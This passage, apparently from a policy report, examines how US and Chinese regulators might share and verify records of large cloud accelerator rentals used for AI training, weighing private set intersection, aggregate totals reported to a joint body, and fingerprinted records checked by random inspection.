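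The regulators first need to find the customers they have in common, ideally without showing each other their full lists. A method called private set intersection lets two parties find the entries they share without revealing the others. Scrambling each company's registration number with the same mathematical function and comparing the results would not protect the lists, because Chinese registration numbers are public and either side could scramble the whole company register and look up every name. Even with private set intersection, a dishonest regulator could submit thousands of companies that were not on its real list to find out which ones the other side had. To prevent this, the regulators would need to fix their lists in advance and let someone audit them.

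The political objections are bigger than the technical ones. China would worry that Washington might use the reports to decide which Chinese companies to put under export restrictions. The agreement could forbid this, but US officials would still know the names they had read, and China would have trouble proving that a later restriction was based on information from the exchange.

American developers would have similar worries about Beijing seeing their records, since the size of a training run can show competitors that a new model is coming. Limiting the exchange to shared customers would protect most American developers, because few would rent large numbers of accelerators in mainland China. Most of the companies exposed would probably be Chinese ones that rent abroad, which makes the design less reciprocal than it looks.

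The American regulator could check some of what it received. If Sinnet and Amazon had recorded different owners for the same registration number, at least one of them would be wrong. But the regulator could not tell from the Singapore records whether the company had really used 2.2 million hours in Beijing.

**Summaries to a joint body.** Under this design, MIIT would keep the names and send only totals to a body run by both governments. If 40 customers in China had together used 200 million accelerator-hours above the reporting limit, the joint body would receive those two numbers. The AI company would account for about 1% of the total, and no one abroad could identify it from the totals.

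The totals have to cover enough customers to hide any one customer's usage. If MIIT reported each region separately, and the AI company was the only large customer in AWS Beijing, the region's total would be essentially that company's usage. Anyone who suspected who the customer was would then know roughly how much it had rented. A single national total would prevent this, but it would also hide whether the partner-operated regions were growing.

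Combined runs are a worse problem. The joint body would count the Beijing and Singapore rentals as two customers with 2.2 million hours each, without knowing that one company was using both to train one model. Totals could show that large-scale training was increasing, but the joint body could easily miss the largest run.

The joint body would also have difficulty checking the totals. If it knew how many accelerators a region had, it could spot a figure that was too high, since 1,000 accelerators can supply at most about 8.8 million hours in a year. But governments are more likely to report too little, and this calculation can't distinguish idle machines from unreported ones. Electricity use would not help much either, because a thousand A100s with their servers and cooling draw roughly a megawatt, which would be hard to notice in a large group of data centres.

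Inspecting samples would work better. Whenever an operator created a large-customer record, it could give the joint body a digital fingerprint of that record. The fingerprint would not reveal the record's contents if the operator mixed in a secret random number. Any later change to the record would produce a different fingerprint. Inspectors could then choose a few fingerprints at random and examine the matching records in Beijing, without taking away copies or names. Chinese inspectors would do the same at American providers.

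This would catch an operator that altered its records later, but not one that entered a false figure at the start or left out a customer. In the AWS regions, Amazon's platform could digitally sign the usage figures as it produced them, so that any tampering could be detected. China might reject signatures controlled by an American company, and Alibaba, which has far more of the market, would need someone else to sign its figures.
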